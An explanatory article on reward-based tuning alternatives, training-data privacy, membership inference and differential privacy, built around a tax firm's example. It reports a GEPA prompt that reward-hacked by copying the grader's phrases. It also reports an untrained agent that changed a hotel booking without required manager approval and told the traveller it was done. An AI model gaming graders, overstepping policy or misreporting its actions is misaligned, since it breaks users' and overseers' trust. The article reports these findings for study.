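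Evolution strategies and GRPO differ more in how they affect abilities the model isn't being trained on. Abdi and colleagues saw accuracy on an unrelated test fall by about 10% during a long run with evolution strategies, while it stayed stable with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO.

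Random drift explains this well. Most directions in which the weights can move have almost no effect on the reward, so nothing corrects the noise in them, and it accumulates. If all of the movement were noise, the total change in the weights after T steps would be

‖Δθ‖ = α√(dT/N)

where d is the number of weights. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. For four billion weights and 100 steps, the formula gives 87, and they measured 87.3. After all four tasks, it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. GRPO's total change was only 1.8. Nearly everything that evolution strategies did to the weights was therefore unrelated to the task, even though the small remainder was enough to learn it.

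Changing only a LoRA adapter should reduce the drift, since an adapter has far fewer weights. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) describes a version of this for agents that adds noise to the adapter's A and B matrices, scores complete rollouts by their final answer, and uses the successful rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. In principle, this lets a user search for an adapter on any host that loads customers' adapters, even if the host offers no training.

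Low-rank noise also requires fewer random numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary noise takes 16.8 million per version. EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), multiplies two thin matrices instead, as LoRA does, and needs only 8,192 at rank 1. The final update can still have a high rank because it adds up the noise from many versions. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that rank-1 noise makes the estimated update only 0.098% more variable for a matrix of this size. They also halved the number of tests by comparing each version with the average of the others instead of with its mirror image. In the same running time, this approach scored 14.1 points higher than EGGROLL on GSM8K with a model of eight billion weights.

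The tax firm has little reason to use evolution strategies. If it tested 30 versions on 16 questions each, a step would take 480 rollouts instead of GRPO's 128, and Hoy and colleagues needed 100 to 300 steps. The method makes more sense for someone whose GPU can run a model but not train it.

A single round of random changes to the weights can sometimes be enough. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that large models have many better versions close to their original weights, so a program can try random changes, keep the best versions and combine their answers. But changing the weights may not matter much. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues left the model frozen and added random numbers to its scores for the next token, which worked at least as well on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting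 good sources of them and voting.

### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt optimisation needs only the ability to send requests to the model. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, is one of the best-known methods. It starts from a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. Choose one of the prompts found so far and run it on a few training questions.
2. Give a language model the prompt, the answers, their scores and any written feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
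3. Run the new prompt on the same questions and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
4. Otherwise, score it on a separate validation set and add it to the collection.

To choose a prompt in step 1, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score on each validation question, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every question, and picks one of the rest at random, favoring prompts that lead on more questions. A prompt that solves a few questions the others miss can therefore still be chosen. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

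Unlike GRPO, GEPA can use written feedback. If a rollout for the van question ends with 4,000, GRPO uses only a reward that marks the answer as wrong. With GEPA, the firm can pass on the accountant's note that the client uses the van 80% for business. The language model can then add an instruction to reduce every deduction by the share of private use.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, using LoRA for the latter, on Qwen3-8B.

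| Task | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details out of requests) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
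| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, with about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts but kept searching. GRPO was clearly better only on AIME, where the hard part is the mathematics rather than understanding what the task requires.

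The largest gains came on tasks whose original prompts gave very little detail. One of the original HotpotQA prompts only told the model to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version explained that the query should find documents the first search missed. A user who had already written good instructions would probably gain less.

The comparison is also weak evidence against GRPO. A gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts suggests the run was not working properly, although Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result with full fine-tuning. The scores depend heavily on how researchers run the model. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) measured 47.3% on AIME 2025 for the same Qwen3-8B before any optimisation, nine points more than Agrawal and colleagues got after GRPO.

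Chen found that a much simpler search can do about as well as GEPA. A language model sees a few random training examples and writes a prompt, and a program scores it on 15 to 50 validation questions. After a set number of attempts, the program keeps the best prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini, the simpler search matched GEPA's average score over the same six tasks, using 1,761 rollouts instead of 3,936 and costing an average of $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA scored six points higher on HotpotQA and also did better on LiveBench-Math, so studying the failures helps on some tasks. These results come from a single run of each method.

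For the tax firm, trying 20 prompts on 50 questions would take about 1,000 requests. With far fewer requests, GEPA may not improve the prompt at all. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that with 250 requests, 15 of 21 GEPA runs on the main model returned the original prompt unchanged. With 1,000 requests, 5% did. The winning prompt's score will be somewhat too high because the search picks the best of 20 noisy results.

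Like training, prompt optimisation may teach the answer format more than the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's MATH-500 score from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by adding an instruction to give exact values instead of decimals. Prompt optimisation can also lead to reward hacking. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt that grew from 5 lines to 195 and included phrases the grader looked for in the output. But a user can read the prompt and delete such lines, which is impossible with an adapter.

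A prompt written for one model can also improve another. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini. The firm could therefore keep much of its work when a provider retires a model.

Users who have the weights can combine training with prompt optimization. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes runs that pause after every six reinforcement learning steps to improve the prompts with GEPA. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) compares LoRA with an automatic search over the prompt and the program around the model. On a 9B model, the adapter alone did as well as the search. On a 4B model, adding an adapter after the search raised the score further.

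### Storing lessons from scored attempts

Another way to use the reward is to keep a list of lessons and add it to every prompt. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, follows GRPO's procedure up to the weight update. The model writes five rollouts per question, and a grader scores them. If the five include both successes and failures, the model summarises each rollout, explains why some did better, and states a short lesson. It then adds the lesson to the list, uses it to correct an existing one, deletes a poor one, or leaves the list unchanged.

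The team ran this three times over 100 mathematics problems, or 1,500 rollouts, with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and a tool for running code. The score rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The learning cost about $18. Lessons that the model wrote without attempting any problems didn't help. Lessons from single rollouts instead of groups produced less than a third of the gain, so comparing good and bad attempts matters.

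The team also points out that its result beats models with 32 billion weights that others had trained by reinforcement learning for $10,000 or more. This is weak evidence about the two methods, because DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights and was already ahead at 80.0% without any lessons. Reinforcement learning had raised one of the trained models, ReTool, by 37 points, from 29.6% to 67.0%. The team's own method raised Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, by 4.4 points. On web searches, the lessons lowered the accuracy of another 32B model, QwQ-32B, from 27.5% to 25.5%.

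Stored lessons suit knowledge that an accountant could write down, such as "check whether the client also uses the asset privately". The firm can correct a lesson the day a rule changes. But it pays for the extra text with every request, and a long list may contain conflicting lessons.

### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest use of a grader changes neither the model nor the prompt. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one the grader prefers. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

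1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and n = 8, this is 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%.

Real gains are smaller because questions differ in difficulty. In the Youtu-Agent Team's web-search tests, DeepSeek's model was right 66.7% of the time. If that chance were the same for every question, the model would get 96% of them right at least once in three attempts. The actual figure was 74.5%, since the model nearly always failed on the hardest questions. The 94% therefore applies to a single question that the model gets right 30% of the time, not to a whole file of questions on which it averages 30%.

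The program also has to recognise the right answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that more samples make a correct answer more likely to be available but don't ensure that the program selects it. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the program picks at random among those it accepts. With p = 0.3, 27% of all answers are right and accepted, while 14% are wrong and accepted. The chosen answer is then right about 66% of the time (27/41). Sampling 100 answers instead of eight wouldn't help, because the same share of the accepted answers would be wrong.

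Best-of-n needs a grader every time someone uses the model, which is a serious problem for the tax firm. Its exact-match grader needs the accountant's figure, which is available for the old questions used in training but not for a new client's question. The firm would have to rely on a judge or on a majority vote among the answers instead. Best-of-n suits programming much better, because the tests are often available before the code.

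It can also take a lot of compute. With n = 8, the model generates seven extra answers per question. After about 1,400 questions, the extra answers match the 9,600 rollouts of the firm's training run, not counting the compute for weight updates and failed runs. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a way to move this search into the weights, so that the model needs less search for each new question.

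### Training a helper for a closed model

A user can also apply reinforcement learning fine-tuning to a small open-weight model that helps a closed one. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to write advice. For each question, the adviser writes several pieces of advice, the closed model answers once with each, and a grader scores the answers. GRPO then updates the adviser, treating the closed model as part of the environment. For harder tasks, the closed model first writes a draft, the adviser comments on it, and the closed model revises it.

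In one of their tests, which is close to the tax firm's task, the model has to calculate the tax due or the refund from a person's tax details and the filing instructions. Trained on 75 examples, the adviser raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8% to 76.8%. An untrained adviser lowered the score to 52.0%, and an adviser whose prompt came from GEPA reached 58.4%, so the gain came from training the adviser. The same adviser then raised the score of GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 examples, so this gain amounts to fewer than five questions.

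Training the adviser with a cheap model and then using it with a better one saves a lot of money. Asawa and colleagues estimate that a run with 200 examples, 20 passes and eight rollouts per example would take 32,000 requests to the closed model and cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. But the advice may help a stronger model less. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, an adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. On MATH-500, advice made no significant difference even to GPT-4o mini, because its training already covered what the adviser could add.

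Training the main model directly is still better when its weights are available. In a translation test with two open-weight models, advice from a 3B model raised a 7B model's score from 31.2 to 39.0. Training the 7B model directly with reinforcement learning raised it to 42.4, so the advice produced about 70% of that gain.

The adviser has to run for every question, unless the user trains it to write one prompt for the whole task. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained such a prompt writer, using a rank-32 LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-9B. It sees ten scored attempts by another model, gpt-oss-20b, and writes a prompt. Its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. On a set of puzzles, its prompts led to 51.6% accuracy, against 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general model. Its prompts also won on a reasoning benchmark but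 lost to Claude Opus 5's on planning, 46.6% to 58.1%. Training took 12,800 prompts, each tested on ten questions, or at least 128,000 requests. That is far too many for one small task, but the skill carried over to other models and to a benchmark the prompt writer had not trained on, so a company with many tasks might find it worthwhile.

A helper can also rerank answers. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a trained 8B model checks two answers from Qwen3-32B and triggers more attempts only if it rates both as wrong. This reached 77% on AIME 2025 with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used. For the tax firm, such a checker could choose the answer in best-of-n when there is no accountant's figure to compare against. A helper could also edit the closed model's draft, but then the small model's mistakes would go straight into the answer.

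### Which methods count as training

Evolution strategies count as reinforcement learning fine-tuning in the broad sense because they change the model's weights using scores for its own answers. When a helper is trained to work with a closed model, the term applies only to the helper. The other methods use the same reward without training anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes best-of-n as related to reinforcement learning but not as training. Despite its name, Training-Free GRPO belongs with prompt optimisation.

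| Method | Access to the main model | What changes | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Writable weights | Its weights | None |
| Prompt optimisation, stored lessons | Requests only | The prompt | A longer prompt |
| Best-of-n | Requests only | Nothing | n − 1 more answers and a grader |
| Trained adviser | Requests only | The adviser's weights | The advice, and sometimes a second answer |

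### When a frontier model with a good prompt is enough

A larger model without further training often outperforms a smaller one that has been trained for the task. On Agrawal and colleagues' six tasks, GPT-4.1 mini, which was not a frontier model, averaged 53.0% with the original prompts, while Qwen3-8B averaged 48.9% after GRPO. GEPA's prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 65.2%. Training-Free GRPO's comparison with the 32B models shows the same pattern.

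The frontier model is likely to do better if the task needs broad knowledge or long reasoning, if an expert can write down the missing instructions, and if there are few enough questions that the price per answer hardly matters. A tuned smaller model has a better chance on a narrow task where success depends on judgement that is hard to write down but easy to score, as with Singhal and colleagues' prompt writer. A small model may also be the only choice if the model has to run on the firm's own machines or answer millions of questions cheaply.

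The tax firm's task looks more like the first kind. It has a modest number of questions, and many of a model's mistakes involve rules that the firm can put in the prompt. The firm should start with a frontier model, include the relevant rules, and use about 1,000 requests to improve the instructions, comparing prompts on some of its 400 training questions. If an accountant cannot describe a common cause for the remaining mistakes, the firm could next try training an adapter or an adviser with the same questions and grader.

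## Where private data goes and what the adapter retains

The tax firm's client questions contain incomes, inheritances and sometimes names. If the firm uses a hosted frontier model, it sends each question to the company that runs the model. If it trains on someone else's machines, it sends several hundred questions at once, and anyone who later gets hold of the adapter may be able to learn something about those questions.

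### Who can see what

A training run handles prompts, reference answers, grader instructions and rollouts. Rollouts usually repeat facts from the prompt, which is easy to overlook because the model writes them. An answer about the inherited field will mention its value and perhaps the relative who left it.

| | Own hardware | Training API | Managed tuning service | Hosted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
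| Prompts | User only | Provider | Provider | Judge's provider, if the judge needs the question |
| Reference answers | User only | User, but the provider can often infer them | Provider | Judge's provider, if the judge compares answers with them |
| Grader instructions | User only | User only | Provider | Judge's provider |
| Rollouts | User only | Provider | Provider | Judge's provider |

A hosted judge exposes private data in addition to whatever the user's training route exposes. If the firm trains on its own GPU but has a commercial model score the explanations, it sends out 9,600 rollouts, the rubric and the accountant's explanations. "Own hardware" here means a machine the firm controls, since the owner of a rented GPU could in principle read everything on it.

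With a training API, the reference answers stay on the firm's computer, but they are not really secret, because the provider holds the rollouts and receives an advantage for each one. If the two rollouts that end in 3,200 get positive advantages and the other six get negative ones, the provider can tell that the reference answer is 3,200.

### What OpenAI's service collected

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service received all four items. The training file contained the prompts and reference answers, and the job request contained the grader. OpenAI's security-policy example used a version of GPT-4o as the judge, which received the fictional company's entire policy with every rollout it scored. A real company that copied the example would have uploaded a whole internal document to grade one-sentence explanations.

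When a customer launched a job, OpenAI began automatically screening the training and test files. After training, it tested the new model in 13 safety categories, two of which covered sensitive data, and blocked models that failed too often. At each validation step, it also stored the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's outputs in its evaluation product. OpenAI scheduled that product to shut down on November 30, 2026. The shutdown won't necessarily delete these records, so former customers may want to ask OpenAI whether it has deleted them.

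OpenAI offered customers a discount on using their tuned model if they agreed, before starting the job, to share their evaluation and fine-tuning data with the company. The discount would not have been worth it for a firm with client records.

### Terms at Thinking Machines Lab and AWS

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, cover its training API, Tinker. The company promises not to train on customers' content or share it with others who want to improve their own technology. It may review the content, automatically or by hand, to check that customers follow the rules. It lists OpenAI's moderation service among its subcontractors, so some text may pass through OpenAI. A clause in the data-processing annex lets the company anonymise personal data and use the result for its own purposes, which is hard to reconcile with its promise not to train on customers'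 content.

The acceptable-use policy is the larger problem for the tax firm. It prohibits customers from uploading health information, financial information or other data that the law requires them to safeguard. The annex also states that "No sensitive data is intended to be transferred." The firm's client questions are financial information, so it shouldn't upload them under the standard terms, even though a training API would otherwise suit it best. A separate enterprise agreement can override these terms.

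The standard terms also offer little compensation if something goes wrong. They cap each side's liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, with some exceptions such as gross negligence. At about $4 a run, the firm's fees would probably never exceed $100 in 12 months, so the cap would be $100.

Amazon Bedrock is a managed service, so it holds all four items. In *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS promises that proprietary data "never leaves AWS's secure, governed environment" during customisation. But the customer must first send the data to AWS, so the promise doesn't help a firm whose records must stay in its own building.

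Bedrock customers can train on stored logs of their earlier requests instead of uploading a new file, according to an AWS blog post. Those logs may contain client details that nobody has checked. AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* explains that the customer must give the training job permission to read the logs and to run the grader's code. The sample policy for the grader names a single function, and the firm should keep its own permissions as narrow.

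Hosted judges have their own terms. For Anthropic's models on Bedrock, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* bars Anthropic from training on customers' inputs or outputs. Such terms limit what a company does with the data, but the data still reaches someone else's computers.

### Why a small adapter can still leak

The adapter can retain more about the firm's clients than the limit of one bit per right-or-wrong reward might suggest. That limit covers only what the update reveals about the reward. The update also depends on every word of the prompt and the rollout, so it would vary with the client's question even if the reward were random.

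A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B also has more than enough capacity to store the firm's 400 questions. It can hold about six million bits, while the questions would take 480,000 if they average 600 characters and good compression reduces them to about two bits per character. TinyLoRA's 13 weights hold only 208 bits, which is too few to store the questions but in principle enough to record whether each of 208 people was in the file.

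How much an adapter stores depends on how it is trained. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the adapter stored secret codes after supervised fine-tuning but not after GRPO.

*TRAP* (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning on student essays, invented job applications and clinical case reports. Models memorised more private details when the dataset was small, the learning rate was high or training continued after results on validation data had stopped improving. They also memorised more when a secret, such as an identity number, couldn't be worked out from the rest of the record. Model size made no consistent difference if training stopped in time.

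### Detecting which questions were in the training file

A membership inference test is used to infer whether a particular example was in the training data. For the tax firm, a successful test could reveal that someone was a client. Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

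Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same 64 mathematics problems, using Qwen2-7B. Their test used the likelihood the model assigned to each problem's reference solution. Its AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.91 after two passes of supervised fine-tuning, but stayed at 0.49 after a matching amount of GRPO. This makes sense, since GRPO checked only the final answer and never trained the model on the reference solution.

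The model's behaviour still changed. Its average accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 others. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the final gap between the two sets is 0.8 to 15.9 points, but the result suggests that the usual tests measure the wrong thing.

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a question was used in training. The test samples several answers to the question from both the base model and the trained model, compares how often each model is right, and measures how far the token probabilities have shifted. On Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion weights, it reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while tests that scored a reference solution stayed below 0.6. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 questions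 from outside the training set, it caught 7% to 15% of the training questions.

The questions that the model was still learning, which are the ones a user most wants to train on, were the easiest to detect, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.94. Questions that both models always got right were close to undetectable, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55.

The tax firm's risk is probably lower than the risk measured in this experiment. A full run made 60 passes through the data, whereas the firm plans three, and the test did little better than guessing early in training. An attacker would also need the client's question, a way to check the answer, and access to both models' token probabilities. If the firm keeps the adapter private, an outsider can at most measure how often the model answers correctly. In one of the runs with the 7B model, a test using only that measurement identified almost none of the training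 questions at the strict threshold.

### Reinforcement learning can expose older secrets

Reinforcement learning can also make private data from earlier training easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal data. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees. Enron's emails are public and were in the models' pretraining data. They left out addresses that a model could guess from the person's name.

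| Model | Addresses recovered before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 |

The models recovered none of 100 invented addresses, so they were recalling real ones rather than guessing more often. Fewer refusals would also explain little of the increase, since DeepSeek-V3.1 refused equally often before and after training. The figures come from each model's best checkpoint, which somewhat overstates the increase, and the experiment covered only one type of data from one company.

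The same might happen with data from a user's own supervised training, though this experiment didn't test that. If the tax firm first trained a model to imitate its client letters and then trained it by reward, the second stage could make names from the letters easier to extract. It would therefore be safer for the firm to leave raw letters out of both stages.

### Training with differential privacy

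Removing names, addresses and account numbers before training helps, but it may not be enough. The sale of an inherited field in a small village, for example, may identify the seller even without a name. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that tuned models can still leak information after such cleaning.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what the trained weights reveal. It requires that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. For two files that differ by one question, and any set O of possible adapters,

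P(adapter from the first file is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(adapter from the second file is in O) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, adapted GRPO to meet this condition. Their program combines all the rollouts for question i into one gradient, gᵢ, shortens it if it is longer than a limit C, and adds random noise z to the total:

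update = (1/m) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z)

Here m is the expected number of questions per step, and z has a standard deviation of σC for each trained weight. The program needs to shorten the gradient for the whole group, because if it limited each rollout separately, a question with eight rollouts could have eight times as much influence.

They trained rank-4 adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 7,000 questions per task, with ε = 8. To isolate the effect of the rewards, they compared each run with an otherwise identical run in which every advantage was zero.

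| Task | Points gained from the rewards | Share of the gain from ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.65 | 85% |
| GSM8K | 3.24 | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 4.26 | 45% |

On the two mathematics tasks, privacy lowered accuracy by only about half a point, but ordinary GRPO had gained only a few points, so there was little to lose. About half of the MATH gain also disappeared when the scorer accepted correct answers in the wrong format. On CommonsenseQA, where there was more to learn, ordinary GRPO scored 5.8 points higher than the private version with the same settings. Private GRPO still beat private supervised fine-tuning by 2.3 to 3.8 points on the mathematics tasks.

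The guarantee at ε = 8 is weak. The share of training questions a membership test can identify is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. Because e⁸ is about 2,981, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could identify nearly every training question without violating the guarantee. At ε = 1, the same test could identify at most about 0.3%. Real attacks usually identify far fewer questions than the bound allows, but ε = 1 is a better target for a user who wants a meaningful guarantee. On MATH, the extra noise lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

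The noise would interfere more with the tax firm's training because the firm has so few questions. Zhao and colleagues used about 128 questions per step. With 16 per step, the same noise would be eight times as large relative to the training signal. The firm would also need to add more noise than they did, because its run uses each question more often.

The guarantee also applies to each question separately, so for a client with five questions in the file, ε = 1 becomes ε = 5. It covers only the finished weights, so a training provider still sees the prompts and rollouts.

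For supervised fine-tuning, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that in a model with one billion weights, differential privacy reduced name leakage most consistently. In larger models, further training on preferred and rejected answers worked better. No method stopped the leakage completely.

### Training together without sharing records

In federated training, several organisations train copies of the same adapter on their own data and send only the updates to a central server, which combines them. This way, ten small tax firms could learn from 4,000 questions without showing one another their files.

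Combining LoRA adapters takes some care. If two firms send B₁, A₁ and B₂, A₂, the average of their changes to the model is

(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)/2

but averaging the matrices separately and then multiplying them gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)/4

which is usually different.

Firms also differ in how useful their data is for training. *Fed-GRPO* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to participants whose rewards vary more. *FGRPO* (2026) also adjusts the weights to handle different data and reward scales, and *FedMOA* (2026) handles participants that use different rewards.

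Sharing adapter updates can expose private data even if the records stay in the office. *TRAP* points out that the trained parameters contain the memorised values. A server that receives one firm's adapter can also compare the model before and after training, as Liu and colleagues' test does. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) combines federated LoRA with differential privacy for supervised fine-tuning, in experiments with 20 simulated participants. For a single tax firm, this setup adds a good deal of work and still requires a GPU in the office.

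### If the tax firm's records may not leave its premises

The firm should train an open-weight model on its own machine. A 24 GB graphics card is enough for a seven-billion-weight model. To score explanations, the firm can use gpt-oss-20b, which fits in about 16 GB and was a more reliable judge than GPT-4o-mini in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison. The judge may need a second card, or it can run alternately with the model in training on the same card.

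Once the firm has downloaded the software and the models, it can disconnect the machine from the internet. Disconnecting it also stops training tools from sending logs with sample answers to an online dashboard.

An accountant should still remove names and change identifying details before training. This is fairly easy with reinforcement learning, which needs only a realistic question and a correct answer. The accountant can change the van's price from 16,000 to 20,000, for example, if they also change the answer from 3,200 to 4,000 and check that the change doesn't cross a tax threshold.

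After training, the firm should compare the model's improvement on the 400 training questions with its improvement on the 100 held-out questions. A large gap means the model has learned something specific to the training questions, which Liu and colleagues' test also detects. In that case, an earlier checkpoint may be safer and just as useful. The firm should store the adapter as securely as the client files. If a client asks the firm to delete their records, it can retrain the adapter without them in a few hours.

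A firm without a suitable graphics card could have an accountant invent a few hundred questions, then train on those through an API. After training, it would need to download the adapter and run the model in the office, because every new client question is private too.

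## What users gain from a run and what the model may lose

Users outside the large labs often report that a training run doubled a model's score, but many of them sell training or training data. Most of the improvement seems to come from the model doing reliably what it could already do some of the time. The model can also get worse at things the reward doesn't measure.

A model's room for improvement on a task is a poor guide to how much it will gain from RL. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (2026), a controlled comparison on public data, found that room for improvement alone was not enough for GRPO to help after supervised fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a model that always fails a task has the most room to improve, but all its answers score zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

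### Results outside the large labs

Most of the six results in the table below come from companies with something to sell. Red Hat's *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards with Training Hub* (2026) promotes the company's own platform. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a run at Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning. Scale AI's *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* and a talk by Kobie Crawford of Snorkel AI, a training-data company, report their companies' own work. *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres* (Bansal, 2026) describes a personal project. oaoage's *TRL* (2026) summarises the last result, which is from Hugging Face.

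| Source | Task | Model and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat (seller) | Calling tools in the right format | Qwen3-4B, 200 examples | 33% | 67% |
| Kundu and Milletari (seller) | Office and customer requests, passed in all 20 attempts | Qwen3.8-27B, 187 tasks | 38 of 507 | 107 of 507 |
| Scale AI (seller) | Writing database queries | Qwen3 models | 18.8% | 40.6% |
| Crawford (seller) | Financial questions that need several tables | Four billion weights, data chosen by experts | 13.9% | 26.6% |
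| Bansal | Finding faster ways to run 113 database queries | Qwen, four billion weights, about 500 worked examples, then rewards | No plan for 99 queries | 44.7% less time than the database's own plans |
| oaoage | Four agents sort numbers together | Qwen3-0.6B, 75 updates | 6.6% | 82.3% |

Red Hat's run used LoRA with GRPO on a single GPU, so it is close to what a small firm would do. But the test had only three prompts. The base model passed one (33%) and the trained model passed two (67%).

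On the prompt where their responses differed, both versions of the model selected a weather tool. The base model described the call and made up a temperature, while the trained model wrote a call that a program could run. Training took five rounds of 200 rollouts. A clearer instruction or an example in the prompt might have fixed the same fault, but Red Hat doesn't report trying either.

Scale AI's test may also have been small. Its three percentages, including 21.9% for a much larger untrained model with 480 billion weights, match 6, 13 and 7 correct answers out of 32. If the test had 32 questions, the small model beat the large one by six questions.

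Bansal's project shows what one person can do with an unusually good reward. A database such as Postgres can run the same query in many ways, and some take far longer than others. The model suggests a way, Postgres runs it, and a clock measures the result. Bansal's illustration fits the formula

reward = log(default time / new time)

A suggestion that cuts the time from 118 to 74 milliseconds gets a reward of +0.47, and one that raises it to 163 gets −0.32. Because the reward is logarithmic, halving the time raises it by as much as doubling the time lowers it. The base model could not produce a plan for 99 of the 113 queries, so Bansal first trained it to imitate attempts by GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model. The trainer and sampler ran on two rented H100 GPUs, and the databases ran on a computer on Bansal's desk.

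Customers' results are harder to judge when they are given as a single percentage. Microsoft reports a 30% improvement at DraftWise, a legal start-up that trained a model to draft and review contracts. From a starting score of 50%, that could mean a rise to 65% (a relative gain) or to 80% (a gain in percentage points).

The most ambitious result comes from *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a project with Thinking Machines Lab. The project used Tinker, the lab's training API, to teach a model to turn questions into database queries. When the model wrote 16 queries for each question and a program chose one by majority vote, it scored above the 92.96% accuracy of human experts. It also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra while costing $0.56 per question, 12–15% of what they cost. The comparison with humans is rough, because their score comes from the original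 benchmark and the model's from a corrected version.

Much of the work went into the data. Zhu, Jin and colleagues audited 2,500 training examples from the benchmark and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong, well above the 30% of wrong answers that most models tolerated in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

They also changed the reward, because a wrong query can return the right result by chance. The tax firm could have the same problem. The correct deduction for the van is 16,000 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 3,200, but a model that wrongly applies a flat rate of 20% also gets 3,200. The accountant could avoid this by changing the client's business use to 70%, so the two rules give different figures.

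### More reliable, but rarely more able

Kundu and Milletari tested an agent on simulated requests by checking the records it left in a database. In one task, a traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of GRPO, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

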